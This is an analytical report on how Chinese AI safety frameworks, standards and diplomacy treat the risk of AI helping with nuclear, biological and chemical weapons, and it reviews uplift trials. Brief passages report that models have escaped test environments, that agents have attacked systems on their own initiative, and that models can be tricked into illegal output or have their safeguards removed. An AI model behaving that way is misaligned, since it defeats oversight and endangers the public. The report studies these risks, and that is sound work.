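# Chinese AI safety frameworks and standards on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons misuse

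## The Chinese bodies, their documents and the force each one has

Since 2024, Chinese standards bodies, ministries and AI companies have published documents about the danger that AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. The best known is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, released in September 2024 and has revised every September since. The current version, 3.0, is dated 14 September 2026. There are also laws, regulations, technical standards and a set of company promises, and the consequences for a firm that disregards them vary widely.

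Western AI developers usually group these weapons as CBRN: chemical, biological, radiological (radioactive material without a nuclear explosion) and nuclear. TC260's first framework uses a similar list but adds missiles and omits radiological weapons. Much of the knowledge behind such weapons is dual-use, meaning that it has legitimate civilian uses, as microbiology does in vaccine making, and can also help someone make or use a weapon. Language models pick up this knowledge from the enormous collections of text they learn from. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes Framework 2.0 as perhaps the Chinese government's fullest acknowledgement of this up to then.

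Developers worry about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. A state weapons programme has its own scientists and may gain little, but a small group without training could gain more, since lack of expertise is one of the things that holds such groups back. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) raises the same concern, that AI makes misuse easier for non-experts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists CBRN as one of four risk tiers, alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

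### Who answers to whom

Most of the Chinese documents come directly or indirectly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, call it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC is a state regulator and also, under a second name, the office of the Communist Party's commission on cyberspace. Its documents appear under both names.

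The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts standards. UNIDIR's *Cyber Policy Portal Database* dates it to 2002 and links it to the Standardization Administration of China, the state authority for standards of every kind. That link is the formal one, but in practice the CAC steers the committee's work on AI. USITO's *TC260 Internal Working Group Conference Held in Qingdao*, an older notice from an American technology trade office, lists the CAC's chief engineer as the committee's vice chairman. Sheehan and Singer place both TC260 and CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to computer emergencies, under the CAC.

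The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) heads a second chain of bodies. It is concerned with growth as much as safety, and it also helps shape AI standards. *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, an English translation of the national guide to AI standard-setting by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists MIIT as first author, ahead of the CAC's Party-side office. MIIT oversees a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, describes CAICT as central to standards, safety evaluations and company commitments. CAICT leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose members include the companies that build the models.

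A network of existing Chinese institutions, including CAICT, presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British government's AI testing institute, though China has no single body in that role. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found few signs that the network itself tests models. Some of its members do, and their tests have included whether a model could advise users on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear, according to the paper.

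### Who wrote the frameworks

Bodies overseen by the CAC produced all three versions, though the drafting body changed. TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024. Framework 2.0 followed a year later. CNCERT/CC organised its drafting under CAC guidance, according to the official announcement, which Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives in English. Framework 2.0's acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei.

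Responsibility for Framework 3.0 returned to TC260. The official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists two CAC-linked participants, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre, along with unnamed research institutes and companies. It does not mention CNCERT/CC, but the list is incomplete, so CNCERT/CC may also have taken part.

None of the three is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, described version 3.0 in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) as a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products.

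The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attack or deliberate abuse), so translators have to choose between them in English titles. TC260's official English version of the first framework has "safety" in the title, but China Daily (2024) called the same document a framework on AI "security". CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), uses "safety" because, according to its note, the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems. The Chinese original's own English title uses "security". Weapons misuse is deliberate abuse, so an English reader might look for it only in documents with "security" in the title and miss those with "safety" instead.

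*Anquan* is also much broader than either English word. In the draft standard on training data, titled *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* in CSET's English translation, it includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule. A Chinese "AI safety" document may therefore contain a lot about politics and very little about weapons.

### From statutes to promises

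Statutes rank highest. The CAC and other ministries cite the Cybersecurity Law first as the basis for their AI rules, and a company that breaks it faces penalties under the law itself, including fines and suspension of business. A general AI law has been slower to come. According to Ng (2024) in *AI Policy in China*, the government had announced plans for one in 2023, but a senior official of the legislature had since leaned towards flexible use of existing rules.

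One or more ministries issue departmental regulations, which rank below statutes. For example, the Interim Measures for generative AI services require developers to register their services and carry out a safety self-assessment. Regulations of this rank tend to rely on penalties set out in other laws. Article 13 of the 2025 rules on labelling AI content leaves violations to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities, who act under the laws that already apply (English text in AGORA, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025).

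The National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) divides national standards into two kinds. Companies must follow mandatory standards, which have the prefix GB. Article 25 bars anyone from selling a product or providing a service that falls short of one. Offenders bear civil liability, have the breach entered in their credit record and face prosecution if it amounts to a crime. The AI example is GB 45438-2025, on labelling. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* says such standards have almost the authority of law, and suggests that they can matter more than the law to compliance staff because they contain the practical detail. Article 10 permits mandatory standards to protect life, health and national security, which looks broad enough to allow one on weapons misuse if the authorities wanted it.

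The state only encourages companies to follow recommended standards, which have the prefix GB/T. GB/T 45654-2025, the basic safety requirements for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. A company does not break the law merely by ignoring it, but can still face consequences. The standard's introduction says that one of its purposes is to support filing and registration, so officials can use it to assess a company's filing. And under Articles 27 and 36 of the Standardization Law, a company that publicly declares that it follows a standard must meet it, and is civilly liable if it does not.

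It is uncertain how much GB/T 45654 constrains companies in practice. CSET questions whether its stricter parts can be enforced given fierce competition and rapid releases. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax are among the organisations that drafted the standard, along with CNCERT/CC and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

TC260 also publishes technical documents in its own name, without the full procedure for a national standard. GB/T 45654 was developed from one dated February 2024. Companies could not be fined for ignoring that document, but Ng found that developers largely followed it in the self-assessments they needed for registration. The frameworks are technical documents too, and the CAC used that term when it announced version 2.0.

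Industry commitments have the least force. The main one is the AI Safety Commitments, which the AIIA published in December 2024 with 17 companies as the first signatories. Companies that break them risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats compliance as an open question and notes that DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed the commitments in 2025.

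### How a line in a framework becomes a duty

The labelling of AI-generated content is the clearest example of guidance becoming an obligation. In Framework 1.0, TC260 asked developers "to clearly label outputs", a brief item in a long list of countermeasures. Draft rules on labelling came out in the same month, according to *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). In January 2025, TC260 followed with a draft plan of the standards it would need to put the framework into practice.

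In March 2025, the CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator jointly issued the final Measures, which create the duty to label. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, came out at the same time and sets out how companies must carry out that duty. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) explains that TC260 and the State Administration for Market Regulation finalised the standard. Article 11 of the Measures requires providers to meet mandatory national standards such as this one.

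The standard requires the text of a label on an image to be at least 5 per cent of the length of the image's shortest side in height. A video label must stay on screen for at least two seconds. For audio, a provider may use a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". Each file's metadata must also contain a hidden label with the name or code of the company that generated the file.

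Both documents took effect on 1 September 2025, after firms had about six months to prepare. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported within days that DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, SenseTime and the platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools. The labeling duty came into force just under a year after the framework mentioned it.

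Not all of this came from the framework. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) points out that the labelling rules carry out requirements already in earlier regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The draft rules also came out in the same month as the framework, so they are very unlikely to be a response to it. TC260 was probably writing down a policy that the CAC already had.

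Weapons misuse received less attention at first. Ng described the binding AI regulations of the time as concerned with social stability and data security. TC260's technical document of February 2024 suggested that providers watch for long-term risks, including misuse in biological and chemical weapons, but it had no concrete tests for them. The committee left these risks out of its first draft of the successor standard that May, so content can be dropped, as well as gain force, on the way from technical document to standard.

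Risk grading, a method for assigning an AI system a risk level, is also moving from framework to formal standard, but more slowly. TC260 introduced it in Framework 2.0 and ten days later invited organisations to help draft a formal standard. In April 2026 a standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications was still at the drafting stage, according to SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026), a list from the European standards bodies' expert in China. The "T" in the standard's project code means that it is recommended, not mandatory.

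### Foreign governments or Chinese firms?

Readers disagree about whom TC260 wrote the frameworks for, which affects how much weight a passage on weapons deserves. The passage may be there to reassure other governments if the frameworks are diplomacy, or it may be an early sign of new rules if they are instructions to Chinese officials and companies.

Good evidence supports the diplomatic reading. TC260 presents Framework 1.0 as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's diplomatic programme on AI, and to build consensus among governments and international organisations. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 came with official English translations. In the announcement translated by Geopolitechs, a CNCERT/CC official said version 2.0 would help cooperation under multilateral mechanisms.

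Sheehan and Singer weigh much the same evidence and conclude that the document is chiefly a roadmap for the Chinese bureaucracy, and that abroad it serves as an example for other countries to copy. They note that the frameworks have led to Chinese standards, and at the time of writing they knew of no international agreement for which the text was groundwork. They also point out that the CAC released version 2.0 during China Cybersecurity Week, a thoroughly domestic event, only a week before the United Nations General Assembly. China took a different proposal to the UN, a loosely worded initiative on spreading the use of AI.

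The argument from timing also holds for Framework 3.0, which TC260 released at the start of the same week in 2026. The argument from the record is weaker for weapons because it relies on labelling, which is a form of information control. Sheehan and Singer themselves identify control of politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules. They count nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0 and leave open how the Party ranks them.

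## How the three TC260 frameworks describe the weapons risk

In Framework 1.0, TC260 restored the warning about biological and chemical weapons that it had dropped from its draft standard four months earlier, and extended it to nuclear weapons and missiles. However, companies do not need the framework for registration.

### One sentence in 2024

Framework 1.0 describes the weapons risk in a single sentence, one of 26 entries in its list of risks. It warns that abuse of AI could seriously harm national security, economic security and public health, and gives two examples. The first concerns nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, which AI could help "non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire and use by "greatly reducing" the skill required. The second is the use of AI to design cyber weapons that could find software flaws automatically and attack a wide range of targets.

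The four verbs cover most of the steps from an idea to an attack, and AI does not help equally with all of them. A chatbot can explain a design, but synthesis takes practical laboratory skill, and acquisition depends on obtaining materials that governments control. TC260 did not say at which step it expected AI to make the most difference.

The entry's choice of weapons probably comes from export control. The entry is headed "Risks of misuse of dual-use items and technologies", and "dual-use items" is the usual term in Chinese export law. China has long had separate export rules for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile goods, the same categories that the entry lists. That would explain why the entry includes missiles, which are a means of delivery and not weapons of mass destruction in themselves, and why it omits radiological weapons. In the same framework, TC260 told developers who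 supply models abroad to comply with export controls.

Framework 1.0 mentions terrorism in its entry on crime, alongside violence, gambling and drugs, and warns there that AI could teach criminal techniques or help create tools for crime. The next entry, on weapons, doesn't mention terrorists. Framework 1.0 says that people without expertise might make these weapons, but not who those people would be or why they would want to.

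### The account of 2025

A year later, Framework 2.0 gave nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons their own passage and explained how AI could add to the risk. Developers train AI on data so broad that it includes basic theory about such weapons, and retrieval tools let a model supplement its training by looking up documents while it answers. Without effective controls, extremists and terrorists could use this combination to gain the knowledge and ability to make and use the weapons, which would weaken existing control regimes and increase the threat to peace and security.

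TC260 called this risk a loss of control over weapons knowledge and capabilities. In AI safety, "loss of control" usually means that an AI system escapes human direction. Here it means that governments can no longer keep this knowledge from people who would misuse it, and the AI may be doing exactly what its user asked.

The actor also changes from a "non-expert" in the 2024 text to a "terrorist" in the 2025 text, which shifts the focus from lack of expertise to intent. The 2025 wording covers a trained chemist who joins an extremist group, whom the 2024 wording left out, but it no longer covers a curious student. A company following the 2025 text would have reason to look for signs of intent as well as inexperience.

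Sheehan and Singer counted the treatment of weapons misuse among Framework 2.0's main advances, but SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European standards specialists, does not mention weapons. It emphasizes risk grading and a new category of "derivative" risks, meaning wider effects on society such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. The difference is probably due partly to audience, since grading would affect firms preparing for Chinese standards sooner than a paragraph on terrorism would.

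### Agents and cyberattacks in 2026

By September 2026, TC260's main concerns had changed. The preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Systems that do this, called agents, plan a series of steps, use software tools and act with limited supervision. In a China Central Television interview that China Daily excerpted, the law professor Wen Yuheng attributed the new emphasis to the tangible effects that agents' actions in virtual space now have in the real world.

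The section on risks from the use of AI opens with two groups of risks, neither of which mentions weapons. The first group has four entries on agents. An agent's identity or permissions may be abused, it may misunderstand its goal or drift from it, its tools may be hijacked or poisoned, and its memory may be corrupted or stolen. The second group is about robots and other AI with a physical body, and covers faulty sensors, injuries, emotional dependence and failures that spread through groups of machines.

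TC260 could have connected agents to weapons misuse, since an agent that plans experiments, runs specialised biology software or operates laboratory equipment might supply some of the skill that a novice lacks. But the committee had taken a similarly practical approach in a separate 90-page report on agents, summarised in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report lists 11 threats, mostly near-term ones such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that cascade from one system to another. Companies that deploy agents already face these problems, so it is reasonable for a standards committee to start there.

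The 2024 framework mentioned cyber weapons in the same sentence as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Framework 3.0 gives cyberattack its own heading, with three entries and a boxed discussion. TC260 repeated its argument about non-experts, writing that AI sharply lowers the technical threshold for an attack because an attacker can give orders in everyday language and might even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. The committee also added the danger that an agent given a legitimate task may break the rules and attack a system on its own initiative. The box refers to tests in which advanced models completed multi-step simulated attacks and broke out of their test environments.

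The 2026 framework may still address the other weapons, since agents, robots and cyberattacks take up only the first part of a section that runs for several more pages. In 2024, TC260 promised timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The corresponding 2026 principle adds risks to human survival and development, and the committee calls for work on agreed rules for catastrophic AI risks. Four days before the release, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in a headline that China's AI regulator had flagged risks where AI meets biology.

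The notice about Framework 3.0 that Xinhua carried says TC260 updated the classification of risks, but not which 2025 entries it kept or reworded. The day after the release, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk that AI could be used to make biological weapons. According to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), the spokesman Guo Jiakun pointed to Framework 3.0 and said that China guards against misuse, but did not discuss biological weapons. The 2025 passage may therefore no longer be TC260's exact wording, but its reasoning can still be checked against evidence.

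### Do models hold the knowledge and give it out?

AI can cause the harm that TC260 described in 2025 only if four conditions are met. Models must contain knowledge that is useful for weapons, or be able to find it, and they must provide it to people who should not have it. Those people must be able to act on it, and existing controls must fail to stop them. If any of these conditions is not met for a given weapon, the danger from AI is much smaller than the passage suggests.

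AI models clearly hold some relevant knowledge. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting and colleagues (2025) asked experts and AI models about practical problems that arise in virus laboratories. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22 per cent on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the experts. Scientists usually learn this kind of troubleshooting from colleagues and from their own failures, so the result shows knowledge well beyond the "basic theory" that worried TC260.

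Basic theory is the weakest part of the committee's case. Libraries have held textbooks on nuclear physics and microbiology for decades, and a model that repeats them adds little beyond convenience. The argument would be stronger if it focused on practical advice tailored to the user's situation, which no textbook can give.

TC260's reference to retrieval tools is more useful, because a model that can search the internet can still answer questions about a subject that was removed from its training data. Framework 1.0 recommends filtering training data, but this can only be one protection among several.

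Whether models give out the knowledge depends on their safeguards, and Framework 3.0 describes how these can fail. It states that developers may train a model too lightly for it to absorb safety rules, and that attackers can trick a model into producing illegal content. It adds that outsiders have difficulty checking the safety rules of closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. With open-weight models, which anyone can download, users may weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot send a repair to every copy.

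The committee made these points about AI in general and did not mention weapons, but they are directly relevant to its 2025 argument. They are especially relevant in China, where leading companies release many of their models as open weights. Sheehan and Singer identified the abuse of open-source models as one of the growing concerns behind Framework 2.0.

Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices access to several leading models and set them biology problems that called for information with possible weapons relevance. Roughly nine in ten participants said they had little difficulty getting information of this kind despite the safeguards. This finding is self-reported, and the information also has legitimate uses in biology, so it does not show that the models would have helped someone who openly stated a plan to cause harm.

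### Can novices act on what they learn?

The claim about novices is the most contested, and researchers have tested it directly, usually with uplift trials. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to two groups, one that can use AI and one that has only ordinary resources such as the internet. They give both groups the same harmless or simulated tasks and compare their success rates.

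Trials published by September 2024 gave little support to TC260's claim that month that AI was "greatly" reducing the skill required. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of the students, who were closer to TC260's non-experts, by 0.25 points. Neither gain was statistically significant.

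Results on written tasks became more worrying as models improved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a trial in which participants spent up to two days drafting plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, according to the company's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect, with novices who had AI about four times as accurate as novices without it. The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results.

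Turning a good written plan into a weapon requires laboratory skills that are difficult to put into words, such as recognising when a culture looks wrong or knowing which step to repeat. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) therefore tested novices in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, they attempted tasks that stood in for the main stages of working with viruses.

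The AI made no significant difference to the main result. About 5 per cent of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without it. Most failed either way, which suggests the difficulty was largely in the physical work.

The details are less reassuring. Only about nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks gave an estimate that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, meaning AI made novices worse, to 2.62, meaning it more than doubled their chances. People with AI also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish.

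These results support some of TC260's four verbs (design, synthesise, acquire and use) better than others. There is now fairly strong evidence that AI helps novices to design, or at least to plan and answer questions, but only weak evidence that it helps them to synthesise. None of the trials tested whether people could acquire controlled materials or use a finished weapon, and no trial could ethically test use.

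The age of the models seriously limits the result. Hong and colleagues used systems from mid-2025, and developers have since released several stronger generations. The trial is good evidence that the mid-2025 systems did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the systems of late 2026, especially those that can see the work at the bench or control equipment themselves.

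Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 safety report which found that several leading laboratories had recently added restrictions to their systems. They could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. This is a lower standard of evidence than a scientific trial uses. A researcher who finds no significant effect has not shown that AI helps novices, but a company with the same data may still be unable to rule it out. TC260's warnings are closer to the companies' standard because they are worded as possibilities, describing what AI "can" do.

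More trials would help, but only if readers could compare them. Researchers disagree about who counts as a non-expert, which weapons to include, what resources the group without AI may use, and how large a gain should cause alarm. Some studies count both biology students and people with no science education as "novices", though AI might help one group far more than the other.

### Would existing controls fail?

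TC260's claim that control regimes would weaken has had the least testing, and its strength depends on the weapon.

The 2025 passage's argument about the spread of knowledge is weak for nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and international controls focus on guarding and accounting for those materials. A group that learned the theory from a chatbot would still lack them. AI might help such a group in other ways, such as planning a theft, but that is different from spreading knowledge.

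Controls on chemical weapons also rely on restricting materials, through international lists of substances. They are harder to enforce because industry uses many of the same chemicals in large quantities. The Chinese government has shown particular concern about chemical risks. According to Concordia AI, its arms-control white paper flagged the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but no other way AI could add to CBRN risks.

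The claim is strongest for biological weapons. Living organisms reproduce, many dangerous ones occur in nature, and ordinary research laboratories contain much of the relevant equipment. Lack of knowledge and skill is therefore a larger part of what stops a malicious person from making a biological weapon. If AI helps people overcome that lack, guards and material inventories cannot easily compensate. Most uplift research has also focused on biology, so the evidence about novices applies more to biological weapons than to the others in TC260's list.

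### What the wording leaves open

TC260 never defined its terms for the people who might misuse AI. "Non-expert" could mean anyone from a teenager to an engineer in an unrelated field. "Terrorists" and "extremists" are narrower, but leave out criminal gangs, lone individuals without a political cause, and governments. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University collection on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, includes transnational criminal groups as well as terrorist organisations. The collection grew partly out of talks in Munich in February 2026 with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation.

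Recent cases suggest that expertise may be the wrong focus. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models, including cases with a possible connection to biological weapons. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the suspected users were scientists, not novices, and Anthropic could not tell whether their research was legitimate. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* goes further, describing researchers who used the models to develop such weapons. The Times' caution is more appropriate if the purpose of the work was unclear.

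Either way, these users do not match Framework 1.0's description, because they already had the skills that a non-expert lacks. They would match the 2025 wording only if they turned out to be terrorists or extremists. A trial with novices also cannot measure what AI adds to a trained scientist's abilities. OpenAI's early study gives some reason to think experts may gain more.

TC260 does not mention states among those who might misuse weapons knowledge. Andrew Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defense, told the Times that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and that companies should deny researchers from those countries access to the most capable models. Beijing rejects such accusations. A Chinese standards committee was unlikely to discuss state programmes, but the omission means that Chinese and American officials can agree that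 AI misuse is dangerous while having different potential misusers in mind.

The amount of uplift is equally vague. "Greatly" is unclear without a baseline, and TC260 did not say whether it was comparing AI with a search engine, a library or no help at all. It also did not say whether it meant relative or absolute risk. The distinction matters because doubling a one-in-ten chance of success adds far more danger than doubling a one-in-a-million chance. Western developers try to address this with capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which they must add safeguards. The sentence in Framework 1.0 sets no such level, so a company could not use it to decide whether a test result is acceptable.

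Grouping the weapons together also makes the text harder to act on. A model might seriously help someone working with viruses but be almost useless to someone who wants a nuclear bomb, yet the same warning would cover both results. A developer would have to decide for itself which weapon to test for first.

The omission of radiological weapons is a smaller gap. The Chinese word for "nuclear" may be broad enough to include them, and a company that screens for nuclear topics would probably also catch many questions about radioactive material. Western documents differ on whether to include them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* defines catastrophic outcomes only for chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, so its list of weapons is shorter than TC260's.

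## What diplomatic, arms-control and Party documents say

Chinese diplomats warned about terrorists' use of AI two years before TC260 linked terrorists to weapons, but their texts hardly mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Among the main state documents on AI from 2023 to 2026, only the November 2025 arms-control white paper directly links AI to any of the three, and it does so only for chemicals.

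### Terrorists, but no weapons

China raised the subject in July 2023, when the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI. In the *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, China's representative Zhang Jun warned, without specifying a weapon or method, that abuse of AI by "terrorist or extremist forces" would pose "a significant threat to international peace and security".

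Three months later, Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), the diplomatic programme behind TC260's first framework. It asks governments to work together against misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups", then asks them, "especially major countries", to be prudent with military AI. It does not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

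China's UN mission may nevertheless have seen a link between the Initiative and biological weapons. Its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, which circulated the Initiative to other governments, lists the Biological Weapons Convention among the related agenda items. This is weak evidence, since the letter also lists sustainable development and cybercrime.

The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2024), from China's main annual AI conference, lists almost the same actors. It calls for joint work to stop them "using AI technologies for illegal activities", which could mean anything from a chemical attack to online fraud. The same sentence also mentions the theft of personal information.

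The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), published a year later, omits the list. None of its thirteen points mentions terrorists, criminal groups, non-state actors or weapons. The closest to doing so is the tenth, on safety, which proposes ways of tracing AI services "to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI technologies" and more sharing of information about threats. One Chinese legal scholar, Li Qiang, nevertheless counts the plan among China's measures against misuse by non-state actors.

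The Action Plan probably omits a warning about terrorists because it was meant for different readers than Framework 2.0. It largely offers developing countries infrastructure, training and open-source technology, and such a warning would have fitted awkwardly into it. The government is unlikely to have stopped worrying about terrorists, since Framework 2.0, which has a passage on terrorists and weapons knowledge, came out only seven weeks later.

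### Biology at Bletchley, chemicals in the white paper

In November 2023, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The governments wrote that they were "especially concerned" about the risks that the most capable AI poses in "cybersecurity and biotechnology". They thought both intentional misuse and failures of control could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration does not mention weapons or terrorists.

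The Bletchley Declaration identifies biotechnology as a dangerous field without saying who might misuse it, while China's Initiative of the previous month says who might misuse AI but doesn't identify a dangerous field. Britain hosted the summit, so the declaration is better evidence of what Beijing would accept than of what it would have written alone. The Action Plan, which China wrote, has no similar sentence about biotechnology.

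The government's most recent statement on weapons is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* compares it with the white papers of 1995 and 2005 and finds that the 2025 paper's biggest innovation is a chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI. The AI part of that chapter is about armed forces. It discusses drone swarms and AI-assisted weapons, and insists that people keep control of weapons systems and take final responsibility for them.

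In the white paper's section on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the State Council Information Office describes the combination of "emerging technologies such as AI" and security concerns about dual-use chemicals as an increasingly prominent problem. It also mentions an international workshop on AI and chemical safety that China held with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the convention. The white paper doesn't explain how AI adds to the danger or who might exploit it.

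The section on biosecurity does not mention AI. It says only that new biotechnologies "face greater risks of misuse and abuse" and that China combats bioterrorism. The omission is odd, because researchers have found the most evidence of uplift in biology, and China had agreed at Bletchley to single out that field. The reason may be institutional. The biological convention has no equivalent of the chemical convention's permanent organisation, which has inspectors and has already begun to address AI. The white paper calls for a dedicated agency for the biological convention and a binding agreement on verification.

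The chapter on nonproliferation comes closest to TC260's argument. In it, the State Council Information Office warns that advances in science and technology have complicated the danger of "non-State actors acquiring WMD", or weapons of mass destruction. AI is an obvious example, but the chapter does not mention it. In the passage on military AI, the office adds that China "takes necessary measures to mitigate proliferation risks", but does not specify whether it means the spread of weapons or of military AI systems.

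Someone who already knew TC260's argument could piece most of it together from these passages. The government did not piece it together, although Framework 2.0 had been public for more than two months.

### Other countries' armies

Nuclear weapons come up more often in China's AI diplomacy than biological or chemical ones, but mostly in connection with the arsenals that states already have. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Concordia AI describes this as a concrete result of the government talks on AI that the two countries had begun that May. Such an agreement reduces the danger that a machine helps start a nuclear war, but it does not address whether a chatbot could help a terrorist build a bomb.

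The director of the American AI Safety Institute attended the first round of talks, and Concordia AI infers from this that the delegations may have discussed catastrophic misuse. Neither side included the topic in its public results.

Military AI has remained the more prominent subject. In September 2026, China's deputy representative at the UN, Sun Lei, urged governments to approach it cautiously to avoid an arms race and strategic miscalculation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That month, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure through cyberattacks.

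The introduction to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a Tsinghua University collection on the two countries and AI, records that Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to resume government talks on AI. They met again in Shenzhen in November. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after the meeting, and that his treasury secretary said both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting added little detail. Guardrails could in principle cover weapons knowledge, but neither government has said that they will.

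### Equal access to technology

Access is the most consistent theme in the diplomatic documents. In the Initiative, China says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, asks for AI to be available "under open-source terms", and objects to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". In the Action Plan, it calls for cross-border open-source communities and lower thresholds for innovation. The only hint of a limit is a reference to the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". The plan does not define "non-sensitive", so it is unclear whether a model with strong knowledge of virology would qualify.

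In the white paper, the government applies the same principle to arms control, accusing some countries of restricting developing countries' peaceful use of science "in the name of nonproliferation". China has taken this complaint to the UN General Assembly, which has passed China's resolution on peaceful uses several times since 2021. China objects mainly to controls that a few countries set among themselves, outside the UN, rather than to export controls as such. In the white paper, the government takes credit for new Chinese regulations on dual-use exports and a single control list, which came into force in December 2024.

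All this is in tension with the weapons warnings. A free download is available to an extremist group as well as to a hospital in Kenya, and TC260 has acknowledged that the developer cannot recall it. The diplomatic documents do not discuss this trade-off, though the UN resolutions of 2024 come a little closer. According to Concordia AI, the General Assembly resolution that China introduced that July was about sharing technology but also called for safeguards against malicious use. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States.

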